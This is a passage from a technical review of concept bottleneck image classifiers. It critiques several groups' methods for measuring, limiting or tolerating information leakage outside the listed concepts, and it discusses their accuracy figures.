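| Smaller | Moreau and colleagues | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |
| Larger | Independently trained | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Larger | Moreau and colleagues | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 |

With the larger network, ordinary independent training gave better concept scores and less leakage than the new model, whose only advantage was label accuracy. That trade is reasonable for some uses, but the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that their model consistently has the lowest leakage.

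Their measure of detection is also weak evidence of recovery. For the news articles, the "true" concept values are similarity ratings from other models, so a low error means only that the model reproduces those ratings. For the birds, the researchers wrote a text description of each photograph from its concept labels and gave it to the model along with the picture, so the model could get "white throat" from the text without detecting it in the picture. They did not test which part of a picture a score depends on.

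### Making accuracy depend on the concept list

Tapli and colleagues want label accuracy to show whether a concept list is relevant. With their non-linear step, accuracy fell by about 25 points when they replaced relevant concepts with random strings. The abstract places this step between the concept scores and the label predictor, but in the method itself it sits between two linear layers inside the concept predictor, where it sets negative values to zero.

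The researchers write that this prevents the model from bypassing its concepts. The step alone can't guarantee that. If r(a) is a when a is positive and zero otherwise, then

r(a) − r(−a) = a

so a layer with two units for each feature can pass every feature on unchanged. What limits the information is the combination of the concept predictor's training, which makes its scores imitate a vision-language model's ratings, and a label predictor that is only linear.

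Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument about random projections shows why the second condition matters, since a sufficiently complex label predictor could learn to undo both the projection and a reversible non-linear step. The 25-point drop is consistent with this argument because Tapli and colleagues kept their label predictor linear. The drop might shrink with a more flexible predictor, which they did not try.

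Their experiments show that one change to the concept predictor makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but not whether the "beak" score in a relevant list detects beaks.

The change also reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of this loss by training the label predictor to imitate a classifier that uses the image features directly, which raised accuracy to about 85.5%. This step trains only the label predictor, so the gain comes from extracting more information from the same concept scores, including any that doesn't belong to the concepts. Concept detection itself doesn't improve. Tapli and colleagues say that these models still need checking for leakage.

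They also propose a way to judge a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that a vision-language model rates highest, turn the ratings into shares that sum to one, and compute their entropy. A low value means a few concepts stand out. With a model called SAIL, relevant concepts for ImageNet100 scored 3.66, words from an article on Roman law 4.50, and random strings 4.57. With CLIP, the relevant concepts and the Roman law words nearly tied at 4.479 and 4.480. On the bird photographs, the Roman law words scored better with CLIP (4.42) than the annotators' bird attributes did (4.46). The measure therefore depends heavily on the vision-language model, and it can fail with CLIP, the one developers use most.

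### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga questions the aim of removing all leakage, because most concept lists are incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and the list omits "scales", the listed concepts won't be enough, even if the model reports them faithfully. Developers can then either accept an inaccurate model or let it use other information from the image. Since people generally want an accurate model, Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling the extra information instead of eliminating it.

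The argument depends on dividing each concept's representation into the part that a correction changes and a remainder. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the remainder contains all the information about the label that the image provides and the true concepts do not.
- **Localisation:** the part that a correction changes tells the label predictor as much as the true concept would.

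Even then, corrections help only if the label predictor uses both parts properly. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error when every concept is set to its true value. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept value is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

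The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, from 7 of the 28 groups. One model has scores for those 22 concepts plus 500 values with no assigned meaning. With the extra loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model restricted to the 22 concepts. Correcting its concept scores raised its accuracy further. Without the extra loss, several leaky designs gained nothing from corrections to the 22 concepts. The results also depend on what a correction overwrites. On an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 attributes listed, the standard joint model was initially more accurate than the independently trained one, but its accuracy dropped when corrections replaced the scores that carried the extra information.

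These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is as easy to interpret as the restricted one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species and found that the leaky model shared an average of 4.3 of them with the restricted model. Two restricted models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with a restricted one. But a list of the largest weights leaves out the combined effect of many small ones. If five concepts each add 2 to a species' total and 500 unnamed values each add 0.05, the concepts add 10 and the unnamed values add 25.

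Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete. The first point is fair, but the second confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's decision. If a linear label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts, their contributions fully account for its total, even when the prediction is poor, whereas in the leaky model they do not fully account for it.

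The paper measures accuracy, corrections, weights and how well the scores match concept labels. It doesn't test which part of the image a score depends on, and its bird labels are assigned per class rather than per image. It also acknowledges that leakage may let a model exploit misleading patterns or cause it to fail on unfamiliar data, and that researchers still need a general way to measure benign leakage.

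### Finding out where the accuracy comes from

If a model may use information outside its concepts, its developers need to know how much of its accuracy depends on that information before they credit the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues give the extra information its own channel and measure the two routes separately. They define

concept share = φ(concepts) / [φ(concepts) + φ(extra channel)]

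where φ is a Shapley value, the average improvement from adding one route before or after the other. The researchers measure improvement by the model's loss, but accuracy makes a simpler example. Suppose the concepts alone improve accuracy over guessing by 50 points, the extra channel alone by 70, and both together by 75. The concepts add 50 if they come first and 5 if they come second, an average of 27.5. The extra channel adds 70 or 25, an average of 47.5. The concept share is 27.5 / 75, or 37%, so most of this model's accuracy comes from outside the concepts.

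To raise the concept share, the researchers switch off the whole extra channel at random during training. The more often it was switched off, the more the models relied on their concepts and gained from corrections. When it was almost never switched off, the concept share fell below one half, the minimum the researchers recommend.

This measure can't detect leakage inside the concept scores, because it would count that information as part of the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues deal with this by specifying which concepts may affect which classes. In the clothing task, "tops" may affect "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", but not "trouser". Without these restrictions or the extra channel, one version of their model reached 90.3% accuracy, far above the 60% that the true concepts support. With the restrictions, it reached 57.3%. In principle, the model could still vary its "tops" score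 to separate T-shirts from pullovers, but its accuracy doesn't suggest that it did.

Adding the extra channel to the restricted model raised label accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, while concept accuracy stayed at 99.1%. If developers report both label accuracies, readers can see that the additional 35 points don't come from the listed concepts. Developers don't need to remove this leakage as long as the explanation includes it.

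The same comparison can't reveal leakage on the bird photographs, because the true class-level concepts already support 100% accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that the extra channel frees the concept scores from having to help predict the label, but concept accuracy on these photographs rose only from 85.7% to 86.8%. A separate channel can make up for a concept missing from the list, but the explanation is still wrong when the model mispredicts a listed concept.
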